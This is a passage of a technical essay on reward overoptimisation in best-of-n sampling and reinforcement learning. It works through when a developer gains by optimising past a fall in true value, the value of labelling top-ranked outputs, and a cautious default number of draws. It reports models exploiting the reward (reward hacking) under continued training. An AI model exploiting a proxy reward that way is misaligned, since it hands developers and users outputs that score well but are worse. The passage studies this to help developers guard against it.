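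Training a model conservatively at one stage may not keep it from exploiting the reward at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset exploited the reward more when training continued on newly generated answers. Developers therefore still need to measure true value in later training, even if they kept the model close to the reference policy early on.

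### Whether to push past a fall

Suppose a developer has measured the example curve up to n = 1,000. True value peaked at 0.76 with 17 draws and has fallen to about 0.1. The developer could run 60,000 draws, but nearly all the winners would then come from the top 0.01% of outputs, which nobody has labelled. Average true value will be about 1 if those outputs are good and about 0 if they are more exploits.

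Let p be the probability that the top band is good. Taking 60,000 draws has an expected true value of about p, and stopping at 17 gives 0.76, so continuing is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.76. A developer who thinks the odds are even should stop. The fall in true value is no reason to raise p, because it shows that the proxy overrates some outputs just below the top band, and whatever gave them high scores could also put bad outputs in the top band.

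Labelling outputs settles the question much better than optimising further. If the developer draws 300,000 outputs for the task and ranks them by proxy score, labelling the top 30 (0.01%) would remove most of the doubt. Starting from even odds, a developer who knew the answer in advance would go to 60,000 draws half the time and stop at 17 the other half, for an average true value of 0.88. The labels are therefore worth up to 0.12 per answer compared with always stopping at 17, before accounting for the compute used by the extra draws.

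The top band may contain both good and bad outputs, in which case the gamble is worth taking if more than about 76% of them are good. If 28 of the 30 are good (93%), the share is about two standard errors above that threshold, but 24 (80%) is too close to it to decide.

The 30 labels also do not count equally. With 60,000 draws from a ranking of 300,000 outputs, about 63% of the winners would come from the top five and nearly all from the top 30. If the failures are concentrated in the top five, the developer should use a smaller n or not go past the fall. At n = 30,000, average true value would still be 0.95 if the whole band is good, and the winners would be spread over more of the labelled outputs.

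These figures apply to one task that the developer will run many times. A service that answers varied prompts needs a separate check for each kind of prompt, because true value can recover on average even if it never recovers on some prompts.

### Cost, harm and reversibility

The computation required may be enough to decide how hard to optimise. Going from 17 draws to 60,000 takes about 3,500 times as much computation and raises true value by at most 0.24. The extra draws are worthwhile only if a fully correct answer is worth more than the cost of about 250,000 draws. That might be true for a proof or a drug candidate, but it is unlikely for a chatbot's reply.

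With best-of-n, a developer can jump from 17 draws to 60,000 without using any answers from the dip, but reinforcement learning has to pass through the intermediate policies. If these serve real users, the value lost on the way counts too. If a service moved along the example curve from 17 draws to 60,000 at a steady rate in log n, its true value would average about 0.45 during the move, compared with 0.76 if it stayed at the peak. Even if the top band turned out to be good, the service would have to run at the far end for about 1.3 times the length of the move to make up the loss. Training on saved prompts, away from users, avoids this loss.

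So far a failed gamble has been worth 0, the same as a useless answer, but some failures are worse. If the exploits in the top band did harm worth −5, the gamble would need a success probability of about 0.96. Thirty labels would also be too few to rule out rare disasters. Even if all 30 outputs were good, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Being able to go back has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer would notice a failed gamble after a tenth of the planned period and return to n = 17 for the rest. The failed gamble would then average 0.68 instead of 0, and a success probability of about 0.24 would justify trying. This assumes that the harm stops when the setting changes and that someone is still collecting true labels, since the proxy score would be high whether the gamble succeeded or failed. If a model's weights have been released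 or its actions cannot be undone, the developer cannot go back and should use the higher threshold.

### The case for a cautious default

When the evidence is unclear, stopping too early usually loses less true value than stopping too late. The example curve is fairly flat near its peak, with a true value of 0.73 at 10 draws and 0.76 at 17, but it falls to 0.38 by 100. A reasonable default is the smallest n whose estimated true value is within one standard error of the highest point in the labelled range. With a standard error of 0.05, that is 9 draws in the example, which gives up about 0.04 in true value and saves nearly half the computation.

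Caution can also lose reward, as it did under the angle rule. In the data from Gui and colleagues, 59 of the 65 pairings had top answers at least as good as the average, so a low cap on all of them would have lost real gains. A developer who has labelled the top of the ranking and found good outputs there has no reason to hold back within the labelled range. The default is meant for optimisation beyond that range, and for any setting past a fall in true value. In those cases, the developer should stay at the measured peak until labels from beyond the fall show that true value has recovered.
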